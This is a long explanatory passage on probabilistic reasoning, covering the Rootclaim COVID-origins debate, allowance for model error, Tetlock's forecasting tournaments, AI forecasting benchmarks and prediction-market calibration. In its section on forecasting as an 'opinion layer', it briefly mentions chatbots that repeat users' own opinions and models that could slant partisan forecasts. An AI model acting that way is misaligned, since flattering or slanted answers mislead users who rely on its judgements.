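Wilf had a more general objection to the figure of 10,000, which was that it did not allow enough for model error, the chance that the reasoning or assumptions behind a probability are wrong. Suppose a prosecutor says that only one innocent person in a billion would match the DNA from a crime scene. An innocent suspect is much more likely to match than that, because laboratories mix up samples and people plant evidence. The prosecutor's figure is correct only if the prosecutor's account of how matches arise is correct. A very small probability is usually smaller than any sensible allowance for model error.

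The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Miller's 1-in-10,000 argument is wrong, and that in that case a leaked virus had a 50% chance of first surfacing at the market. These numbers are invented too. The probability of the cluster after a lab leak is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0251.

If a natural origin made the cluster certain, the Bayes factor would be 1 / 0.0251, or about 40. In the earlier example, where the other evidence favoured a leak by 30 to 1, this factor lowers the probability of a natural origin from 99.7% to 57%. Almost all of the 0.0251 comes from the chance of error, so the factor would still be about 40 if Miller had argued for one in a million instead of one in 10,000.

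The result is very sensitive to the 5% chance of error, though. With a 1% chance, the factor is about 200 and the probability of a natural origin is 87%. With a 0.1% chance, the factor is about 1,700 and the probability is 98%. Nobody can measure the chance that an argument like this is wrong, so choosing a figure is a matter of judgment.

It is also possible to leave too much room for error. Alexander imagines a hundred far-fetched reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow. Someone who gives each a 1% chance, and treats them as independent, will conclude that the sun has only a 37% chance of rising. Evidence can also be strong enough to overcome very long odds. A lottery winner who has been paid the jackpot is right to believe they won, even though the odds against it were 100 million to 1. Alexander didn't find Wilf's specific objections to the market argument convincing, but he accepted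 that this was different from being 10,000 to 1 sure that they were wrong.

Errors of this kind get into careful published work. In 2022 *Science* published a Bayesian analysis by Jonathan Pekar and 28 co-authors, who found that the virus had more likely jumped to humans twice than once. According to Econ Journal Watch's *Michael Weissman on Lab Leak and Science*, Angus McCowan noticed a basic error in the analysis, and correcting it reverses the result using the same data and simulations. Weissman, who favours a lab leak, says in his *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that the number of jumps doesn't matter much for where the virus came from. But the case suggests that 5% isn't an outlandish allowance for error in a complicated argument.

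### Multiplying steps that depend on each other

One of Miller's slides listed about twenty things that would all have had to happen for the Wuhan institute to create and leak the virus. He gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 1 in 5 × 10²⁵. Multiplying them is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier events having happened.

Alexander gives an example from the furin cleavage site, which has an unusual sequence. Suppose a laboratory had a 1-in-10 chance of choosing one odd feature and a 1-in-20 chance of choosing another. If the choices were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 200. But a laboratory that has made one odd choice may be testing odd designs on purpose. If that raises the chance of the second choice to 1 in 2, the chance of both is 1 in 20. Over twenty steps, errors from assuming independence can multiply into a factor of billions.

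Deigin suggested that the scientists might have wanted to imitate nature. Rootclaim dealt reasonably with this explanation, which sounds as if it could excuse anything, by counting its improbability only once. Suppose there is a 1-in-20 chance that a laboratory making such a virus would try to make it look natural. Then all the natural-looking features together can lower the odds of a laboratory origin by a factor of at most 20, however many there are.

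Supporters of the lab-leak hypothesis make the same mistake in the other direction. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19* (2024), a forum post, criticises an argument that multiplied the improbabilities of the outbreak beginning near the laboratory and beginning soon after the 2018 grant proposal. The proposal is part of what makes both the place and the date look suspicious, so the argument counts it twice. The post compares this to shuffling a deck of cards, finding mostly hearts and spades in the top half, and treating the excess of clubs and diamonds in the bottom half as a second coincidence.

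The coincidences are also weaker evidence because people noticed them afterwards. A virus that causes a pandemic is likely to have some rare feature that helps it infect people, since otherwise it wouldn't have spread around the world. So although none of about 800 related viruses has a furin cleavage site, this doesn't justify a factor of 800 in favor of a laboratory origin, because the pandemic virus isn't a random draw from that group.

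### Unequal caution

Wilf's main complaint about the verdict was that he had allowed for model error and Miller hadn't. Wilf says he could have argued that the furin cleavage site had only a one-in-a-million chance of evolving naturally, but he gave it a factor of just 20. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024), he writes that judges who couldn't decide between the sides ended up with "some average of the two", which favoured whoever had given the more extreme numbers.

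The arithmetic supports him. If both sides use raw figures, a Bayes factor of a million for the furin cleavage site against 10,000 for the market favours a lab leak by 100 to 1. If both are cautious, 20 against the 40 calculated above favours a natural origin by 2 to 1. If only Wilf is cautious, 20 against 10,000 favours a natural origin by 500 to 1. An AI model that collects Bayes factors from different sources could easily mix cautious and raw ones in this way, because the number alone doesn't show whether its author has already allowed for error. The model should check this for every factor.

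In the follow-up post, Alexander explains that Wilf had also mentioned extreme odds during the debate, 700 million to 1 for a lab leak, to show the odds the evidence would give without any allowance for human error. Miller's slide parodied this. Wilf later asked Alexander to use his cautious figures in the comparison, but Miller never produced cautious figures of his own. This is a large part of why the six final estimates in the table cover 23 orders of magnitude.

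The numbers also probably did not decide the verdict. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before giving a calculation, which he included because it seemed fair to offer his own after criticising Rootclaim's. He said he was "not convinced that this Bayesian calculation is even an appropriate way" to compare the hypotheses. Van Treuren reasoned intuitively, did the calculation separately, and was relieved when the two results agreed. He thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people still use intuition to choose the evidence and the values, where it is harder to see.

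Alexander had a similar experience. His first calculation contained errors and gave a 99.999% probability of a natural origin. He planned to ignore it and go on believing about 90%. The corrected version gave 95%, but he says it was a coincidence that this was close to his real belief. His admission is fairly damaging for the method, since people learn little from a calculation they accept only when it matches their intuition. Other people can still use the calculation to see where the intuition lies, which is how the table above could isolate the market.

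### Other estimates, and what "low confidence" means

The Good Judgment Project also asked its superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, about the origin of COVID-19. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries. The CIA, Germany's foreign intelligence service (the BND) and a scientific advisory group to the WHO made their own assessments. Weissman (2026) has since argued against a market origin in a new manuscript.

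| Source | Date | View on a lab leak |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | Early 2024 | 25% |
| 168 surveyed experts | Early 2024 | 21% on average |
| Levin | 2024–25 | Bayes factor of 14,900 in favour |
| CIA | January 2025 | More likely than a natural origin, with low confidence |
| BND | 2020, reported March 2025 | 80–95% |
| WHO's advisory group | June 2025 | Not ruled out, but the available evidence favours an animal origin |
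| Weissman | August 2026 | "Much more probable" than a natural origin |

American intelligence standards distinguish probability, which is how likely a claim is to be true, from confidence, which describes the quality of the information and reasoning behind the judgement. Readers can easily mistake the CIA's "low confidence" for a low probability. Its statement means that it put a lab leak above 50%, without saying how far above, and based this on thin or conflicting information. Because the CIA gave no specific probability, its judgement can't be scored or averaged with the others.

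Somebody who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads. Somebody who knows only that a coin is bent, but not which way, also says 50%. Ten heads in a row should barely change the first person's estimate but should change the second's a lot. A low-confidence estimate is like the second person's, because a small amount of new evidence could change it greatly. An AI model could report both a probability and its confidence in it, with a statement such as "about 60%, but one good document from Wuhan could take this to 20% or 95%" (the figures are only illustrative).

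The BND gave a range, but German newspapers reported it five years after the assessment, and the evidence behind it remains secret. Outsiders can't tell which factors the range depends on, or whether those factors allow for error. The WHO's group said that China had not provided the early genetic sequences and laboratory records it had requested, so the group could neither investigate a leak properly nor exclude one.

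Levin's estimate is the easiest to break into its parts. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, quotes the four Bayes factors he multiplied: 2.3 for the outbreak starting in China, 20 for it starting in Wuhan in particular, 27 for the pattern of cases with no known link to the market, and 12 for the pattern of cases among the market's vendors. The last two together favour a lab leak by 324 to 1, whereas Miller used the early market cases to argue for a factor of thousands in the opposite direction. Starting from even odds, Levin's combined factor of 14,900 gives a 99.99% probability of a lab leak. A reader who thinks there is a 5% chance that the whole analysis is worthless, and would assign 50% in that case, should arrive at 97.5%. A reader who thinks Levin is wrong about the market in particular would have to return to the argument between Miller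 and Wilf.

Weissman lists signs that COVID had spread fairly widely before the first cases linked to the market, and writes that unless all of them are spurious, it almost certainly did not begin there. In the debate, Miller had disputed several claims of early cases, and Alexander adds that tests of about 30,000 blood donations from autumn 2019 found no antibodies. Rasmussen, in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*, accepts that nobody can prove there was no leak, but judges that the evidence as a whole fits infection from animals at the market, much as happened with the first SARS virus.

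The two lowest estimates of a lab leak come from the largest groups, which is some reason to give them more weight. But they aren't independent of the other estimates. The superforecasters named the Rootclaim debate as one of the ten sources they found most interesting, so Miller's performance may have influenced the judges, Alexander and the superforecasters. The expert survey has a different weakness, because a substantial share of respondents apparently claimed to know a study that the organisers had made up. Averaging all these figures as if they were independent would repeat the mistake of multiplying the probabilities of dependent steps as if the steps were independent.

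### Testing the method without knowing the answer

It may never be possible to score any of these probabilities, because the records that could settle the question are in China and may no longer exist. Rootclaim publishes a track record, but its leading example is a chemical attack in Syria. Rootclaim blames rebels for the attack, while Western governments blame the Syrian government. Rootclaim counts the case as a success because of a later investigation by people connected with Rootclaim. A record like that can't show whether its probabilities are calibrated, because no source that both sides accept has resolved the claim.

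Alexander suggests a way to test Wilf's method without knowing the correct answers. Wilf would train five people in it, give them the same hard questions and see whether they independently reach similar probabilities. A version of this test could easily be run on an AI model by asking it for each Bayes factor in many separate conversations, as in the stability test for sycophancy. If its factor for the market cluster ranges from 5 to 5,000, a final answer of "83%" is misleading, and the model should give the full range that its factors imply. Agreement across conversations would be weaker evidence of reliability than agreement among five people, because every conversation draws on the same training and would repeat the same mistakes.

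The model should also show the parts of its estimate separately. Fairfield and Charman (2022), in *Recasting the Debate on COVID-19 Origins in Bayesian Terms*, propose separating the starting odds, which come from earlier epidemics, from the weight of the evidence about this virus. They note that some experts find the evidence for a natural origin weak but still think past epidemics favour it. A single percentage would hide that. The model could instead give its starting odds, how much the market evidence changes them, and how much all the other evidence does, so that a reader who disagrees about the market can change that number and recalculate the odds.

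None of this shows that the final probability is accurate. Showing that would require the method to work on questions whose answers become known. For instance, scientists traced the first SARS virus to palm civets, so one could apply the method to the evidence available in the first weeks of that outbreak and compare its conclusion with theirs. But a model's training data would already include the answer, so a fair test would need questions that were still unanswered when the model was trained.

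## Forecasting tournaments, from Tetlock's experts to AI systems

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. An AI model can't have learned the outcomes in training because they haven't happened yet. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did more than anyone to develop the method, starting with forecasts by political experts.

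From the 1980s to the early 2000s, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probabilities from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three futures, such as a country's economy growing faster, more slowly, or at the same rate as before. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better on average than someone who gave each future the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. The better experts differed from the worse ones mostly in how they thought. Those who explained nearly everything with one big idea, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", were less accurate than the "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily.

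According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), experts whose predictions failed often said that the event had almost happened or that it would happen eventually. A question with a deadline rules out the second excuse, because an expert who gave an 80% chance of a government falling by December loses points if it hasn't fallen by then. The paper also suggests that if supporters of one policy keep giving more accurate probabilities than their opponents in tournaments, the opponents will face growing pressure to admit mistakes.

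### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the research agency of the US intelligence services began a much larger test. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for the same questions, which resolved within a few weeks to several months. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. After each year, the project named roughly the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together. Tetlock reports in *How much better can we get* that these teams forecast events 400 days ahead as accurately as regular forecasters did 150 days ahead.

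The best volunteers tended to score well on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, to look for evidence against their own views, and to revise their forecasts often and in small steps. In randomised experiments, a short course on probability, including the use of base rates, made forecasters more accurate, and so did working in teams.

The project also gained accuracy by combining forecasts. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) mentions weighted averaging in log-odds. If one forecaster says 90% and another says 99%, the ordinary average is 94.5%. Their odds are 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, and averaging the logarithms of those odds gives about 30 to 1, or 97%. Forecasters with better records can be given more weight.

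### Partisan bias

Ordinary voters' forecasts are clearly partisan. Donald Granberg and Edward Brent found that, in surveys from American presidential elections between 1952 and 1980, people who expected their preferred candidate to win outnumbered those who expected a loss by about four to one. Among Tetlock's experts, being on the left or the right made little difference to overall accuracy. This doesn't show that they were unbiased, because if each side overestimated the events it hoped for by the same amount, both would get the same score.

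Experts can also share a bias. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, asks experts about the chances of specific political events. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the experts' median forecasts for six events next to a version that corrects for their pessimism. The pessimism could come from partisanship or from the ordinary tendency of specialists to worry about their subject.

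There seems to be little direct evidence on whether superforecasters escape partisan bias. Selecting people for accuracy should remove the worst wishful thinkers, because they score badly, but a mild slant barely worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose 60% of the events that a party's supporters would welcome actually happen, and a forecaster who supports the party gives each of them 70%. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 instead of the 0.24 she would get by giving each 60%. She could easily make up for that by being slightly better informed than others, and still be selected.

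To find partisan slant, someone would have to sort the questions by which party would welcome a "yes" and compare Democrats' and Republicans' errors on each kind. An overall score can't reveal slant for either a person or a model.

### Whether the extra digits mean anything

People often object to figures like 63% because nobody can know the future that precisely. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people even doubt whether a unique event, such as Greece leaving the eurozone, can have a probability. Bayesians usually reply that the number describes a person's belief about the event, and that beliefs about unique events guide policy all the time.

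One can test whether the extra digits in forecasts carry information by rounding a large set of forecasts to coarser categories and checking whether the scores get worse. If the digits were just noise, rounding would not worsen the scores. In 2018, Friedman, Baker and colleagues ran this test on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They grouped the numbers into categories that match common verbal expressions, including those that American intelligence analysts are told to use, and the forecasts consistently became less accurate.

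Suppose, for example, that "likely" covers everything from 55% to 80%, and readers take it to mean the midpoint, 67.5%. A well-calibrated forecaster who would have said 57% for one event and 78% for another now calls both "likely". Each forecast, as readers understand it, is off by 10.5 percentage points, which adds 0.011 to its expected Brier score.

How precise a probability should be depends on the forecaster's skill. When Good Judgment researchers rounded superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10 points, their Brier scores became significantly worse. The same rounding made no clear difference to the scores of less skilled forecasters. A model no better than the less skilled forecasters could therefore say "about 60%" instead of 63% without a clear loss of accuracy.

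Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to verbal descriptions of uncertainty in foreign-policy debates. One of their examples is the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had given the plan a "fair" chance of success. General Gray, who worked on the assessment, meant about 30%, but others took the word as encouragement. Friedman and colleagues cite an account in which Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures.

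All of this evidence comes from questions that resolved. It shows that probabilities about politics aren't always spuriously precise, but it can't justify the precision of a particular estimate like Grok's 75–85%, because no track record exists for claims of that kind.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the design. Every two weeks the systems get 500 yes-or-no questions of two types:

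- **Dataset questions.** A program generates 250 of these from regularly updated data. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average.
- **Market questions.** The other 250 come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

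The superforecasters answered only one round of questions, in July 2024, so newer systems answer different ones. To compare the systems with the superforecasters, the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's own Brier score, so a forecaster gets little credit for correctly predicting an outcome that was nearly certain according to the market.

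In October 2025 the superforecasters still led, with an adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model (lower is better). If the trend continued in a straight line, models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, though that estimate had a wide margin of error. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* claimed that a new system had already matched them. Many such early claims used questions that had already resolved, where a careless web search can turn up the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of this research, did not accept them as conclusive.

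In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model combine them. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, AI systems had already caught up in May.

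"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The data therefore fit equal skill, but also a modest advantage for either side. The institute acknowledges this and promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

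### A two-year-old baseline and borrowed prices

Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, argues that the institute compared improving machines with forecasts from 2024 by people who had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising. The objection is sound, though the company has an obvious interest in the result. Hatch adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer models and the superforecasters had answered none of the same questions.

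The other objection is that models may be repeating market prices. On its main leaderboard, ForecastBench shows each forecaster a recent market price for every market question. Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and that 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much forecasters added to the price. The analysis converts Brier scores to an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. ForecastBench runs some basic models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. Typical results were:

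| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The basic models were barely better than always saying 50% when they weren't given the market price. Giving them the price helped, but they would have done better still by just copying it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi and the superforecasters seemed to beat it, and with so many entries, about two would be expected to seem better by luck. Dominus still takes these two seriously because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

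The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% looked "about right". Checking the market first is a good way to forecast whether India and Pakistan will fight, but forecasters can't do this for claims that have no market price, which include most claims about what a law did. A good score on market questions is therefore weak evidence of how well the same system would judge those claims.

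Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Superforecasters gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% probability, while the market was in the low 90s. Their advantage was small, a difference of 0.006 in Brier score if the market's probability was 92%.

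### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a contest that avoids much of this. Ten of its professional forecasters, known as Pros, answer the same live questions as AI bots, and the site hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bot team consists of the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't get a bot selected. The spring 2026 contest had 99 shared questions.

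For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability the bots gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero means a tie. The last column below converts each average score into an example where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 60% probability.

| Contest | Bots' score against Pros | Bots' probability if Pros said 60% |
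|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros' lead in the last two contests was well within the range of chance. The best individuals may still have an edge, since four of the ten Pros finished the summer ahead of every individual bot. Metaculus's Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and bots can look up prices on other sites. Still, these results are better evidence than ForecastBench's extrapolation, and they support the same conclusion. On questions that resolve within a few months, teams of AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human teams.

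de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had argued a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, one of the companies that build these systems. He credits their thoroughness: for a question about an Ethiopian election, Preseen's system read official results in Amharic.

News articles can also mislead a model. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four older models questions from the first half of 2025, with and without news articles. One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without the news, a model correctly predicted that they would not. After reading headlines that described such a rise as "likely", it predicted that they would. But headlines about what a government may do are weak evidence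 that it will act by a deadline.

Something seems to have gone wrong in the scoring behind their calibration figures. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but got a Brier score of 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Someone who was certain of every answer and right 88% of the time would score 0.12. Probably the model sometimes gave its confidence in the answer "no" and the researchers scored it as the probability of "yes". Anyone who asks a model for a probability should specify which claim it applies to.

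### Forecasting as an "opinion layer"

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests a use for these systems that bears directly on political questions. The post starts from the complaint that chatbots either decline to have opinions or repeat the user's own. Alexander doesn't want chatbots to preach, but he thinks it is a waste to keep capable systems silent on the questions where good thinking matters most. He proposes forecasting as the "opinion layer" of AI. A benchmark would show which method predicts best, and a model would use that method to state the probable consequences of a choice.

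Suppose a user asks how to vote in a presidential election between JD Vance and Gavin Newsom. The model would describe what the country might look like under each, perhaps with a higher chance of recession under one, and then discuss which future the user prefers, without recommending a candidate.

This division of labour is attractive because it leaves the values to the voter and gives the model's number a better basis than the preferences of the company that built it. But the division isn't complete, because somebody has to choose which consequences to list. A forecast that covers growth and unemployment but leaves out abortion access or deportations favours some voters' concerns over others'. Letting users name the outcomes they care about would help.

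A benchmark score would not show that a model is politically neutral, either. Suppose a tenth of the questions are partisan, and a model slants its answers to those by 10 points towards one party. Its average Brier score gets worse by about 0.001. Dominus estimates that the 95% confidence interval for Cassi's score on market questions is about 0.035 wide, so nobody would notice the difference. Showing neutrality would require the breakdown by party described above and the stability test for sycophancy.

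The voting example is also harder than an ordinary forecast, because only one candidate will take office and the forecasts for the other can never be scored. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on "if" questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind superforecasters on these questions.

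The most serious limit of the tournaments is that they cover weeks or months, while voters care about what a policy will do over decades. A short record can hide errors that matter a great deal later. Suppose a policy has a 3% chance each year of setting off a financial crisis, and a model estimates the chance at 2%. On a one-year question, this error of one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to the model's expected Brier score. Over twenty years, the true chance of at least one crisis is 46%, but the model's estimate implies 33%. No realistic number of one-year questions would expose the mistake, even though this example assumes that the yearly risk stays the same and the model is wrong only about its size. Real policies are harder to forecast over twenty years because people respond to them and later governments change them.

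Alexander concedes much of this. He is confident that AI forecasters would beat the average person on how mass immigration will affect Western societies over many decades, but he isn't sure they would beat the thoughtful people a reader already trusts. He also asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, a cause his own movement is putting money and effort into. One gave it 1% and the other 2.2%. He decided the question was outside what they are good at, and admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject their advice the first time it challenged his worldview.

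His reason is reasonable. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and in the summer of 2026 the best people and systems gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. But a campaigner on any political question could make the same objection to an unwelcome number, often with some justification, because the long-run effects of most policies are outside the range of what anyone has tested. Agreement between forecasters doesn't show that their forecast is reliable either. When Alexander asked whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040, two AI systems gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three may be right, but they may also agree because they relied on the same record of failed vaccines.

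The proposal works best if the model says what track record, if any, supports each number. It could give a probability that the United States will enter a recession within a year of the election, and cite its score on similar economic questions. If a user asks how the winner's presidency would affect living standards by 2050, the model could give a wide range, explain which assumptions the range depends on, and say that no forecaster has a track record of predicting that far ahead.

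Alexander expects AI forecasters to disagree sometimes, perhaps because a company or a government has biased one of them. He would let them bet against each other on prediction markets and trust whichever one wins money from the others. That could expose a biased forecaster when the question is whether there will be a recession next year, but a bet on living standards in 2050 wouldn't pay out until long after people had voted.

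## Political prediction markets as a source of probabilities

On a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. A contract might pay $1 if Democrats win the Senate and nothing if they don't. If it sells for 70 cents, a trader who thinks Democrats have an 80% chance expects to make 10 cents by buying it. A trader who puts their chance at 60% can take the other side for 30 cents, and also expects to make 10 cents because that side is worth 40 cents to him. The price moves until the two sides balance, and news reports often present a price of 70 cents as a 70% probability.

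Kalshi and Polymarket run the best-known markets on American politics. Kalshi is a federally regulated New York firm, while Polymarket's main platform uses cryptocurrency and operates offshore (Undark, 2026).

### What the price measures

When a contract costs 70 cents, traders' average probability for the event may not be 70%. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considers traders who care only about expected profit and each put a fixed budget on whichever side looks underpriced to them. Every contract pairs a "yes" side costing 70 cents with a "no" side costing 30, so 70% of the money must be on "yes". That money comes from people whose probability is above 70%, but you can't tell from the price how far above, because someone who is 71% sure stakes as much as someone who is 99% sure.

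The average belief, weighted by money, could therefore be anywhere between 49% and 91%. It would be near 49% if "yes" bettors put the chance barely above 70% and "no" bettors were certain the event won't happen (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0). It would be near 91% if "yes" bettors were certain it will happen and "no" bettors put the chance just under 70% (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7). At a price of 95 cents, the range is much narrower, from 90% to nearly 100%.

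Real markets are probably not that extreme. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2005) replied that the price is usually close to the average belief under a broad class of assumptions. Manski accepts that the price equals the average belief if traders are cautious in a particular way, staking more when they see a bigger advantage. Fees also distort prices slightly. At a price of 70 cents, Kalshi charges about 1.5 cents per contract, so a trader who thinks the event is 71% likely has no reason to buy.

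Traders can be wrong on average, so the only way to find out whether a price of 70 cents means a 70% chance is to check how often contracts at that price pay out.

### Political prices are too close to 50%

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, did this for 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, covering 429,000 contracts up to the end of 2025. The method, logistic recalibration, fits a straight line between prices and outcomes in log-odds:

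log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the price

The intercept *a* shifts every probability towards "yes" or towards "no". If *a* is zero, a slope *b* of 1 means that prices are well calibrated. A slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

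| Time before the contract closes | Politics | Sports | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 hours | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 1–2 days | 1.52 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| 2 days to a week | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| A week to a month | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Over a month | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.37 |

Suppose a political contract costs 70 cents about a week before it resolves. The odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Multiplying log-odds by 1.83 is the same as raising the odds to the power 1.83, which gives 4.7 to 1, or roughly 83%. This calculation uses only the slope and leaves out the formula's intercept, which could raise or lower the answer.

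Two other results support the general pattern. In an analysis that didn't assume a straight line, political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time. The slope for political contracts on Polymarket averaged 1.45.

The size of the correction is much less certain, because political contracts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose traders correctly give a candidate a 60% chance in each of seven similar states, and a national swing delivers all seven. Every 60-cent contract pays out, so the prices look much too close to 50% even though they were right. Le allows for correlation between trades on the same event, which makes the standard errors about fifty times larger. But that calculation probably counts states that vote on the same night as separate events, so the true uncertainty may be even larger. The slopes also varied within politics, from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts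 about the Trump administration and from 1.19 to 4.02 for governors' races.

### Markets and polling models in 2024

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared market prices with polling models over the last month of the 2024 campaign. The table shows average daily Brier scores, where lower is better. PredictIt is a small exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, and Silver Bulletin is Nate Silver's model.

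| Forecaster | President, national | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

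The markets did clearly better on the presidency, barely better on the Senate, and worse on the House. Kalshi's House contracts had been open for only six days and had attracted $236,000 in total.

The presidential result is only weak evidence that Polymarket forecast better than the models. Polymarket gave Trump 59.5% on average, and the models gave him 50–51%. If Harris had won, Polymarket would have scored about 0.35 and the models about 0.25, reversing their ranking. Averaging thirty daily scores doesn't strengthen the evidence, because all thirty forecasts were about the same election. Trump's victory favors a forecast of 59.5% over one of 50% by a Bayes factor of only 0.595 / 0.5, or about 1.2.

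The seven battleground states add less evidence than they seem to, because Trump won all of them and polling errors in one state usually appear in similar states too. A forecaster who leaned towards Trump therefore gained in every one. Crane and Strumpf also calculate that anyone who used a polling model to bet against Kalshi every day would have lost at least 92 cents of each dollar on the national race, but those bets also depended on one result. They acknowledge that their data covers a single election. Kalshi supplied its trading records for the study.

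Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, were much less favourable to the same markets. Across more than 2,500 contracts from the final five weeks, they found that the price favoured the outcome that occurred in 93% of PredictIt's markets, 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Part of the difference comes from what each platform lists. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that Polymarket has many niche contracts, such as whether a candidate will say a certain word in a speech, and that these were the least accurate. With the type of contract taken into account, Kalshi and Polymarket were about equally accurate, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

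However, these percentages are a poor test of probabilities. A perfectly calibrated platform could score 67% on this measure because it lists many close questions.

The stronger criticism is that prices were inconsistent. A Harris contract and a Trump contract should together have cost $1, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they didn't. If one exchange sold Harris at 40 cents and another sold Trump at 57, a trader could have bought both for 97 cents and collected $1 whichever candidate won. Traders who don't take such profits aren't using all the available information. However, a discrepancy of two or three cents matters little to someone who wants to know whether a candidate's chance is nearer 60% or 90%. Slightly inconsistent prices can still be better than a polling model.

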